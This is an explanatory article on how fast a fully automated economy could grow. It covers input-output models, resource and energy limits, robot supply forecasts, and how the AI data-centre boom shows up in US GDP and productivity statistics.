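Rapid growth would force mining companies to use poorer ores. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock would require mining about as much again. Today's ore contains about 0.5 percent copper. By the time the economy had doubled, new mines would be working ore with 0.37 percent copper, and producing each tonne would take 1.4 times as much capital as today. In an economy ten times today's size, ore would contain about 0.15 percent copper, and each tonne would take 3.3 times as much capital as today. Below about 0.1 percent, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them would take perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

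Copper would not stop growth, though, because aluminium can replace it in most wiring and motors. Iron matters more to an economy that mostly builds machines and factories. Producing a tonne of iron would take only 1.4 times as much capital in an economy ten times as large. Binder estimates that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 over the first several doublings.

Oil is scarcer. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the capital stock with today's methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion of them, and an economy five times as large would need more than remains. Gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

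Binder therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity. Power plants need a lot of capital for what they produce, so growth slows. At the costs projected for 2030, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, so capital doubles in 17 to 18 months. The solar figure is optimistic because four hours of storage doesn't last through a night and the model leaves out the extra transmission lines. Energy could slow growth about as much as a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing, and far more than ore would.

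### How delays slow growth

A factory uses up steel and concrete long before it produces anything. To see how much this matters, let K(t) be the capital in use at time t, and suppose each unit produces new capital at a rate of a per year. If new capital starts work τ (tau) years after the economy commits resources to it, then the capital that comes into use today depends on how much capital existed τ years ago:

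dK/dt = a × K(t − τ)

If the economy grows at a steady rate g, K is proportional to e^(gt). Substituting this and dividing both sides by e^(gt) gives

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The factor e^(−gτ) is the economy's size when the projects start divided by its size when they finish. Because g is on both sides of the equation, the easiest way to solve it is to guess g and keep substituting the result back in. For a = 0.8 and a delay of half a year, a first guess of 0.8 gives 0.8 × e^(−0.4) = 0.54. Substituting 0.54 gives 0.61, and after a few more rounds the result settles at 0.59.

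| Delay before new capital works | Growth rate and doubling time at a = 0.8 | Growth rate and doubling time at a = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 (10 months) | 1.60 (5 months) |
| Half a year | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.98 (8 months) |
| Two years | 0.38 (22 months) | 0.54 (15 months) |

A two-year delay adds less than two years to the doubling time, because existing capital keeps producing while new capital is under construction. But the faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more a delay reduces its growth rate. Doubling *a* would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but it shortens the doubling time by less than a third when the delay is two years.

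Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders commit materials gradually and the last ones go in just before the factory opens. With delays of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the annual growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, so the economy would still double in about 18 months.

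Those delays leave out time spent waiting in queues and for permits. Leaving out queues is reasonable for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, because turbine factories would have grown along with everything else. Permit times depend on governments, so they can't be calculated from industrial capacity.

### How much would people reinvest?

People will want to consume some of what the machines produce. If they consumed half of it, the economy would grow about half as fast, and both the economy and consumption would double roughly every 20 months, not counting any delays.

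Economists often estimate how much people would choose to save with the Ramsey model, in which

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the self-reproduction rate, ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Binder lowers r to 0.59 to allow for delays and costlier mining and fuel. With ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, which match Binder's published results, growth is about 0.32 a year, and the economy doubles in a little over two years.

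That would mean reinvesting more than half of net output. Binder argues that Americans' current consumption, about four fifths of what they produce, is a poor guide because extra factories are of little use today without workers to staff them. Competition would also give countries a reason to save more than the model predicts. If two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, one that does so will produce more than twice as much after two years as one that reinvests half.

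Most of these tests change only one or two assumptions. We can roughly combine the worst of them by converting growth rates into years and adding the extra years from each. Dividing 1 by the growth rate gives the number of years an economy takes to produce as much capital as it already has, which is 1.3 years at a rate of 0.79. More expensive robots and computing add 0.9 years, and an energy system based on solar power adds 1.0, for a total of about 3.1 years and a rate of 0.32. With Binder's usual delays and half of output going to consumption, the economy would then double every four and a half years, growing by about 16 percent a year. That is about half the threshold for explosive growth but far above any rate the United States has sustained in peacetime. The economy would therefore double yearly only if most of Binder's assumptions held at once.

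### Production methods for cheap labour

Manufacturers chose today's methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In a fully automated economy the reverse would be true, since robots and computers would do a person's work for about 8 percent of the present wage. In the third part of the series, Binder estimates how much faster the economy could grow if firms chose their methods again, using only existing or past techniques.

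The safest change is to remove things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Firms could also run every plant more like the best ones, use more labour in place of machinery, and build equipment that is cheaper but wears out sooner. Durability is worth little in an economy that doubles every year, because the capital stock would be a thousand times larger by the time a machine was ten years old.

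Older production methods could also help. If labour were free, the US economy of 1947 could have reproduced itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017, because American firms have since replaced workers with machinery. A 1947 steel mill with 50 workers and little equipment could therefore suit a robot economy better than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of equipment. Binder identified 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare over time, and used a computer to choose the best method for each from those used in five different years between 1947 and 2017.

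| Production methods, with short construction delays | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without offices and other things that only people need | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| Also with better management, more labour and cheaper equipment | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Best methods from five years since 1947, without things that only people need, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | about 5 months |

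Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, which would double capital in four to eight months. The evidence gets weaker further down the table. The highest rates in the last two rows rely on guesses by the AI model Claude, made without measurements, about how much cheaper each type of equipment could be. If Binder removes only what people need and restricts old methods to products that can be compared in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, the rate is 1.12, or doubling in about seven months. All these rates also assume that permits take no time and that builders everywhere match the fastest projects so far. Binder did not recalculate the effects of scarce ore and oil for the new methods.

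### How fast could the energy supply grow?

The fourth part of the series allows for better technology and looks for a physical limit, starting with energy. The energy payback time is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If it is 1.6 years, the power system can't grow faster than 1/1.6, or about 0.6 a year, even if nothing else limits its growth.

That is roughly the figure Binder calculates for an electrified US economy that runs on today's solar panels. A machine-tool factory needs only about four weeks to produce the equivalent of its own inputs, so energy is the tighter limit. But in a version of the model that still uses fossil fuels and ignores delays, making all energy free raises the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

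Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. Binder instead designs a plastic film thinner than a tenth of a millimetre, which machines would roll out over the ground, staple down and replace after about a year. The design also includes a 1,000-kilometre power line and batteries made mostly of iron ore. The whole system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. After adding the energy and time it takes to build the factories, Binder finds that the system could double no faster than every 16 days.

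This limit applies to one industry and doesn't forecast growth for the whole economy. The film relies on perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers don't yet use on this scale, and engineers have tested a key battery material for only hundreds of hours. By the time the system supplied 100 terawatts, about five times the world's current energy use, it would have used up known reserves of iodine and caesium. Binder thinks robots and chips, which have much longer supply chains, could be the tighter limit. The calculation is good evidence that energy would not permanently keep doubling times above a year, but it gives little indication of how soon anyone could build such a system.

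### Robots that get cheaper with experience

Binder assumes no new inventions in the first three parts. The research group Forethought expects growth to keep accelerating as robots improve. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it describes as a rough research note, the group divides the process into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving advice. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers who switch to manual jobs. This is probably far too high. The best firms already employ many of the best workers, so the first two gains overlap. Twice as many manual workers would need more equipment. Binder attributes only about a third of the gap between top and average factories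 to things AI could fix. Fixing them would make the average factory roughly 10 percent more productive, compared with Forethought's threefold gain from better-run firms.

In the second stage, robots run the factories and make more robots. Forethought estimates the first doubling time in two ways. The first uses US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, the sector would take about two years to produce as much capital as it has, though running day and night under AI management might shorten this to a year. The second considers a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the need to build new factories raises the estimate to a year or two. Forethought gives its overall estimate as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. The first method is a simpler version of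 Binder's, so the similar result isn't independent confirmation.

Robots would then get cheaper as manufacturers gained experience. Forethought has no reliable data for robots, so it uses data from other industries. To halve costs, production must double about three times in the economy as a whole, between one and ten times in chemicals, and 0.2 times for computer chips. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate of the robot population doubled.

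This would lead to extremely fast growth within a few years. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, each doubling takes about 79 percent as long as the one before. The first 11 would take about four and a half years in total, and the twelfth less than a month. If the pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite before the end of the fifth year, so the pattern would have to end before then.

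Binder's results suggest it would break early. In that model, even free robots and computing would raise the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.85, because most of the capital is in buildings, machinery and power plants. Experience would have to make all of these cheaper, and Forethought acknowledges that one kind of capital with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest. In Lafond and colleagues' wartime data, experience explained only about half of the fall in costs.

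The third stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build larger things. Forethought argues that small objects are quicker to build and points to living things as evidence. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rat populations in about six weeks. To estimate how many robots the Earth could support, Forethought assumes that they could use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and need 100 watts each. That would be enough for 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. On the same learning curves, doubling times would fall to a few days or less before the number of robots reached that limit.

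Living things show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly, but a fruit fly feeds on material that other organisms have already made, and it doesn't have to produce steel, chips or electricity. Learning curves are also unreliable over a billionfold increase, far more than almost any industry has experienced. Forethought's later stages are therefore much more speculative than doubling in a year or two, which relies on equipment that already exists.

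### What the calculation leaves open

Binder's calculation assumes full automation, so it can't show whether or when that will happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

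However, full automation here does not have to include every job. The economy needs robots that can mine, build, manufacture and generate power, but it can grow without robot nurses or babysitters. Binder adds that a few tasks only people can do would not stop growth at first. If one task in 20 still needed people, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At one doubling a year, AI would have a little over four years to learn the remaining task. The argument is strong for a task such as tidying up building sites, but much weaker for one that few people could learn in that time, such as aligning the mirrors in a chip-printing machine.

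Chips raise a similar problem with equipment. An input-output table treats each industry's products as interchangeable, so a shortage of one crucial machine doesn't show up. In the two-industry example, suppose every machine also needed a special bearing, and the only plant that could make bearings took three years to double its output. The economy could then double only every three years, even if bearings were a tiny share of its costs. Advanced lithography machines could limit growth in the same way. The recipe for chip-making machinery in Binder's tables also comes from American firms, not from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines.

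Binder, who comments online as djbinder, replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that starting more plants could make up for long construction times. Binder also conceded that the shortage might be hidden inside a larger industry and promised to check. Starting more plants would help only once the economy had enough machines to equip them.

The need for chips also depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. If it took 1,000 times as much as expected, replacing one office worker would require more than $3 million of data-centre equipment, so firms would keep the worker. Binder agrees that growth could slow a lot in that case, but doubts this would last, because AI keeps getting cheaper to run.

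Growth also requires demand for what the economy produces. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That would support at least three doublings, if the people who want the goods can pay for them. After that, growth would depend more on competition between firms and countries, including military competition. Governments have bought enormous quantities of weapons in wartime, but forecasting that they would do so for years in peacetime is a political judgement that input-output tables can't support.

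Governments could also ban the machines. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because factories would move to a more permissive state or country, which would soon become much richer and better armed. This is plausible for robots and ordinary factories, which many countries could build, but less so for advanced chips, because a few countries control the supply.

Even with robots, chips, buyers and permission, growth could not begin at the self-reproduction rate, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that changing this mix would take several years.

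## How long would the change from today's economy take?

A fully automated economy could double its capital in about a year only if it already had the right mix of industries. Binder calculates that, starting with today's mix, electricity output would take about four years to double after full automation and another two to double again. With longer construction delays and less investment, the first doubling could take almost seven years. Before full automation, robots would have to become capable enough, and manufacturers would have to make millions of them.

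### Why growth would start slowly

The fastest-growing economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes far more machinery than today's, and basic metals such as steel make up 6.7 percent of its output, compared with 0.6 percent today. These shares are measured at today's prices, which would change, but today's economy clearly lacks most of the industries it would need to grow rapidly.

In the two-industry example of steel and machines, suppose that 80 of the economy's 100 machines can only make consumer goods. Of the rest, five are in the steelworks and 15 are in the machine shop. The shop makes 15 new machines a year, but ten replace worn-out ones, so the economy gains only five.

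If the economy holds consumption constant and puts every additional machine into steel and machine-making, growth speeds up. The number of machines rises by 7 percent in the first year, 13 percent in the second, 21 percent in the third and 34 percent in the fourth. The first doubling takes 4.1 years, the second 1.6 and the third 1.3. Later doublings take close to 13 months, as they would in an economy that made only steel and machines.

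### Starting an automated sector from scratch

Binder first estimates the length of the change with a simple formula. Each year, investors divert a share i of today's GDP, written Y, into a separate automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at its self-reproduction rate, g. Its capital K therefore changes at the rate

dK/dt = gK + iY

The first term is what the sector builds for itself, and the second is what the rest of the economy contributes. If the sector starts with nothing and Y stays constant, the solution is

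K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Let c be the amount of capital it takes to produce one unit of output a year. Total output has doubled once the automated sector produces Y by itself, which takes capital of cY. Setting K equal to cY and rearranging gives e^(gt) = 1 + cg/i, so the time to the first doubling is

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + cg/i)

The table uses c = 2.5, roughly the current US figure.

| Share of GDP diverted each year (i) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
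|---|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 6.4 years | 4.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 percent | 9.2 years | 5.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 percent | 14 years | 8.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 0.1 percent | 22 years | 12 years | 6.7 years |

The share has little effect on the wait. Cutting it from 13 to 0.1 percent, a 130-fold reduction, only triples the wait at g = 0.6. If investors put in half as much, the automated sector is half as large at every date, so it reaches any given size about one doubling time later, which is 14 months at g = 0.6. A lower growth rate, by contrast, lengthens every doubling. With a share of 0.1 percent, halving g from 0.6 to 0.3 adds about ten years.

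Binder treats 13 percent as the upper limit for the share, because the United States invests that much of its GDP in buildings, equipment and housing. The automated sector would have little use for most of the rest of GDP, such as restaurant meals and haircuts.

But even a 13 percent share looks too high. If capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year, the economy must invest 12.5 percent of output just to replace what wears out. Diverting nearly all of this investment would shrink the rest of the economy's capital by almost a fifth in four years, yet the formula holds the output of that part of the economy constant. Shares of 1 to 5 percent are easier to sustain, and they imply a first doubling in about six to eight years at g = 0.6.

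### A model with 71 industries

The formula also assumes that a dollar of GDP can always buy whatever the automated sector needs next. But a machine-tool maker with a full order book can't deliver more just because a customer has the money.

Binder's larger model accounts for this with the 2017 US input-output tables, simplified to 71 industries. A hypothetical planner continually decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to add more. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows, and households keep consuming as much as they do today. Production methods stay the same, except that robots and AI replace workers.

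The result hardly depends on which goods the planner ultimately wants. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 15 years would still do best to build steelworks and machine shops first and switch to shoe factories near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by taking the motorway even if it isn't on the direct route.

In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months if new capital starts producing immediately. Utilities, which mainly supply electricity and gas, grow much more slowly because they are already a large part of the economy and take a lot of capital to expand. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size.

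| Years after full automation until energy output reaches | Twice today's level | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run for the same hours as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Free robots and computing would bring the first doubling forward by only about two months if plants kept today's hours. Running plants around the clock would bring it forward by almost two years.

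Dismantling unneeded buildings and equipment for their parts would hardly speed up the change. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of this is housing, which is of little use for building factories, and people still need most of the rest. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of each asset's value, energy output would double at most a few months sooner.

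These calculations measure time from full automation, when machines can do all the work that production requires. If AI could do all office work in 2030 but robots could not do the physical work until 2035, the first doubling would come in 2037 at the earliest.

### How delays and consumption change the result

The table above assumes that new capital starts work at once and that households never consume more than they do today. The next table relaxes both assumptions but still assumes that plants run around the clock. Each cell gives the years until energy output first doubles, followed by the additional years until it doubles again.

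| Limit on reinvestment | No delay | Average delay of half a year | Average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything beyond today's consumption | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50 percent of output | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30 percent of output | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up the first doubling, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster. Limiting reinvestment to half of output delays the doubling by only about two months and gives households some of the benefit much sooner. If consumption stayed at today's level, reinvestment would pass 60 percent of output by the second year and approach 90 percent by the fourth, which voters seem very unlikely to accept outside a war.

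Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. With half of output reinvested and a delay of half a year, energy output grows by about 17 percent a year during the first doubling, close to the growth of US GDP in the early 1940s, and by 35 percent a year during the second. Growth therefore becomes explosive only several years after full automation. In the slowest case in the table, energy output grows by about 11 percent a year at first, much like China's GDP in its fastest decade.

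The delays behind the four-to-five-year range are probably too short for the first doubling. An average delay of half a year means a typical project takes about a year. Gas plants now take two to three years, and people would have to build many of the first ones at today's speed. The model also assumes that every plant runs day and night from the start, when there would be hardly any robots to work the extra shifts. An average delay of one year is more realistic for this period, which puts the first doubling at about six to seven years.

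Mines could take longer still. A reader of Forethought's note on the industrial explosion pointed out that a typical mine needs a decade or more of exploration, then almost two years of planning and permits, and then more than two and a half years of construction. An author replied that builders could start more mines at the same time. If a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year, each three-year cycle could open eight times as many mines as the last. This is a good answer for later doublings, but at first the extra ore would have to come from existing mines, because the new ones would still be under construction.

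The change could also be faster, because investors may already have built far more robots, chip plants and power stations than exist today by the time AI can do all the work. Binder's model starts from the economy of 2017 and does not include this extra investment.

Binder expects physical goods to get more expensive at the start of the boom, because investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers. Underused factories would raise production, and they might employ more people than before until there were enough robots to replace them.

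### What can robots do now?

Binder argues that AGI would quickly lead to capable robots. Remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require understanding how objects move, so an AI that could do all of them should also be able to control a machine. The hardware is already good in some respects. Industrial arms have been more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and more recently to perform surgery.

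This shows that a machine under skilled control can do delicate work, but it is weaker evidence that the machine can do it quickly and cheaply. Remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, partly because each machine still needed an operator. AI would remove the cost of the operator, but it wouldn't make a slow gripper faster or give it a sense of touch.

So far, robots do only a little of this work. Denain and Rivière found in April 2026 that most humanoid robots could do little useful work, and that people bought them mainly for research or marketing. Other robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

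According to Binder, general-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. They handle high-level control, such as choosing what to do next. Developers use similar training methods for the fine movements, with recordings of people operating robots remotely as the data. This supports Binder's view that progress in general AI carries over to physical work.

But factories also need robots to be reliable. A robot that succeeds at each step 96 percent of the time would complete a ten-step job without a mistake only about two thirds of the time. A robot's ability to fold laundry is therefore weak evidence that robots could work a full shift without help.

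These abilities still fall far short of what full automation would require. An automated economy would need robots that can repair a furnace, lay pipes on a muddy site and install a turbine, with few people available to help when something goes wrong.

### How many robots could manufacturers make?

Even if robots became capable overnight, manufacturers could not supply many at first. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, and at that rate would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. They put little weight on this projection because production started from almost nothing and few buyers used the robots for productive work. According to Forethought, the total number of robots of all kinds most recently took six years to double.

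The supply of components would be the next limit. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current output of each component would be enough for if no other industry bought any. The last column gives the increase in output needed to make ten million humanoids a year.

| Component | Humanoids a year at current output | Increase needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as thighs | 500,000 | 20-fold |
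| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold |

Reducers, the precise gearboxes in a robot's joints, limit robot production most, but some other industries would also have to expand severalfold at the same time. Denain and Rivière caution that manufacturers publish little data on some of these parts, so actual output may be higher. Cameras, batteries and bearings are no obstacle, because other industries already use them in very large numbers.

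Suppose demand surges at the end of 2027, when manufacturers would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They would spend much of 2028 building factories. Denain and Rivière think an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and the factories open on time. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably simple hands. Tesla's current hand design has about 50 actuators, the devices that move its joints, but the company Physical Intelligence has shown that robots can do high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

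These forecasts are a rough check on Binder's model, in which the number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. If output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to between 5 and 10 million at the end of 2030, and kept growing at that rate, manufacturers would have made about 13 to 28 million by the end of 2031. If output reached only 1.5 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030, they would have made 4 to 8 million. Binder's figure therefore requires the expansion of robot production to go well.

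The comparison isn't exact, because Denain and Rivière leave out any help from the robots themselves. Binder's robots also don't have to be humanoids. Self-driving excavators and robotic arms on wheels, which use different parts, could do much of the work.

If each robot did the work of four people, twenty million robots could do the work of roughly half the American workforce. In Binder's model, power plants and raw materials limit growth more than the supply of robots does. But the model's 71 industries are too broad to show a shortage of a single part, such as reducers, so a shortage like that could still cause an early delay.

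### Could AI raise physical output by directing people?

Until there are enough robots, AI could direct human workers. It could advise each worker through a phone, use recordings from the phones to improve a whole factory's methods, or coordinate hundreds of people on a building site. Forethought estimates a tenfold rise in physical output and thinks it could happen this way within a few years.

Some evidence supports the assumed gains from more productive workers and better-run firms. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Forethought also estimates that the most productive firms are about three times as productive as the average. For office workers who move to manual jobs, it says only that the gain "could easily be another 2X".

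None of this evidence comes from trials in which AI directed manual workers. Wages vary by region and employer as well as by how good workers are. A skilled bricklayer also has strength and practised hands, which a beginner can't get from an AI's spoken instructions. On an assembly line, the speed of the line limits everyone's output, however good they are.

One reader of Forethought's note objected that the best workers might be many times better than the average, which would make the potential gain larger. Another replied that studies find such extreme differences mainly in elite office jobs. A third doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers far outnumber office workers worldwide and some people who lost office jobs might prefer to live on benefits.

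The gain from better-run firms looks the most exaggerated. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a factory that outperforms 90 percent of its industry produces only about 50 percent more than the average from the same inputs. AI could plausibly close a third of that gap, which would raise the average factory's output by roughly 15 percent.

The larger problem is equipment. Suppose Forethought is right that workers could become twice as productive and twice as numerous, quadrupling effective labour. If production depends equally on labour and equipment, and the stock of equipment is fixed, output rises 1.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them is 0.5 and twofold when it is 1. The table adds the gain from better-run firms.

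| Gain from better-run firms | Total rise in output at σ = 0.5 | Total rise in output at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 1.8-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 50 percent | 2.4-fold | 3-fold |
| Threefold, as Forethought assumes | 4.8-fold | 6-fold |

Even with all of Forethought's numbers, output would grow much less than tenfold. Second shifts would help, since additional workers could use the same machines at night. If this doubled the use of all equipment and better-run firms added a 15 percent gain, output would rise about threefold. The doubling is optimistic, because many steelworks, refineries and power plants already run day and night.

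A two- to threefold rise therefore seems possible under favourable assumptions, but a nearly tenfold rise would require a lot of new equipment. Even spread over five years, a threefold rise would mean growth of about 25 percent a year. Firms could start quickly because most workers already have phones, but employees would have to accept constant monitoring. Forethought acknowledges that regulation and people's ability to adapt would also affect the pace.

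Such a rise could also help the robot economy start slightly sooner. If AI-directed workers made enough extra machinery for investors to divert 10 percent of today's GDP to the automated sector instead of 5 percent, the first doubling would take 4.6 years instead of 5.7 under Binder's formula with g = 0.6.

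## Is AI already raising measured output, and would GDP show it?

By late 2026, building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, but using AI had not clearly raised national productivity. GDP leaves out some of what AI adds, but it would still show a boom in factories and machinery, and no such boom has begun in the United States.

### What building data centres has added

American companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres, computers and communications equipment. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated the effect on the economy using a model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. He counted only spending above its 2015–2022 trend, an excess that reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. In the model, this extra spending raised GDP by about 0.3 percent and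 lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

The effect is small because foreign companies make most of the equipment. When an American company buys a $50,000 server from abroad, statisticians add $50,000 to investment and subtract $50,000 as an import, so GDP stays the same. Furman assumes that imports make up about 90 percent of spending on computers, 80 percent on communications equipment and 10 percent on construction, or 75 percent overall. That leaves American producers with extra sales worth about 0.3 percent of GDP. The people who earn this money spend some of it, but the Federal Reserve responds by raising interest rates, which holds back homebuilding and other investment.

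The import share is uncertain. Federal Reserve economists put it at about half, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. At that share, American producers would gain about 0.65 percent of GDP before any change in interest rates. Furman thinks the trade data imply a share above 75 percent.

The boom has also raised share prices, and shareholders spend more when they feel richer. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that Americans spend an extra 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares gain, which would explain about half of the growth in consumer spending in 2025. Adding this stock market effect doubles Furman's estimate to about 0.6 percent of GDP. The added half depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so it could disappear even if no data centres close.

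Much larger figures have circulated. Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025. That calculation counts imported equipment in full and leaves out what would have happened without the boom. Furman noted that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. The newer estimate deals with both problems. Spread over the roughly two years since the boom began, 0.3 percent of GDP is less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year.

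### The missing Nvidia income

Some of the output that the accounts treat as foreign is American. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, pays companies such as TSMC to make them in Asia, and sells most of them to foreign firms that build servers. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a simplified example. Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells it on to an American data centre for $50,000. Of that $50,000, Nvidia added $30,000 and foreign companies added $20,000.

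| Per chip | With Nvidia's contribution recorded | In the official accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data centre's owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on US GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The error is in the second row. The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so subtracting the import removes American output along with foreign output. A $30,000 export should offset this, but customs officers record exports only when goods leave the country, and these chips were made abroad. No foreign company pays Nvidia for a licence either, so the money doesn't appear as an export of intellectual property. Taiwan correctly leaves the $30,000 out of its own GDP, so no country counts it.

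Apple's designs mostly don't get lost in this way, although Apple also manufactures abroad. An iPhone enters the United States at the price Apple paid the factory, and Apple adds its markup there.

Epoch AI uses Nvidia's US operating income to approximate the missing value, and calculates that official figures have recently understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. This matches Furman's 0.3 percent only by coincidence, because his figure is a rise in the level of GDP over about two years. Epoch AI also projects that the gap could approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028 if Nvidia's income keeps growing at its current pace. That would require Nvidia to add roughly $600 billion to its annual profit in a single year, so the projection is more useful as a warning about the method than as a forecast.

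International guidelines updated in 2025 call for countries to record such sales as exports, but the United States took five years to implement the previous update. Until it implements this one, economists can also look at gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes and does include Nvidia's earnings. That measure has errors too, partly because people underreport their income to tax authorities.

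The correction matters for measuring how much Americans earn from AI. It matters less for the question of physical deployment, because the missing money pays for chip design, and the factories that make the chips are already counted in Taiwan's statistics.

### Has using AI made workers more productive?

The main official measure of productivity is output per hour worked in businesses outside farming. It rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

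| Growth in output per hour, percent per year | Business outside farming | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 2.2 (since 1947) | 2.0 (since 1987) |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

Productivity outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. But the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6 percent, and a figure that can be revised this much within weeks is weak evidence of a lasting change.

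Growth has been faster since 2019 than in the decade before, but ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. They still expect large effects eventually.

If AI were raising productivity growth, it should have accelerated most in the industries that can use AI most. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts US industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, than in the least exposed, which includes construction and transport. But each group's trend has changed little over time, so AI can't explain the gap.

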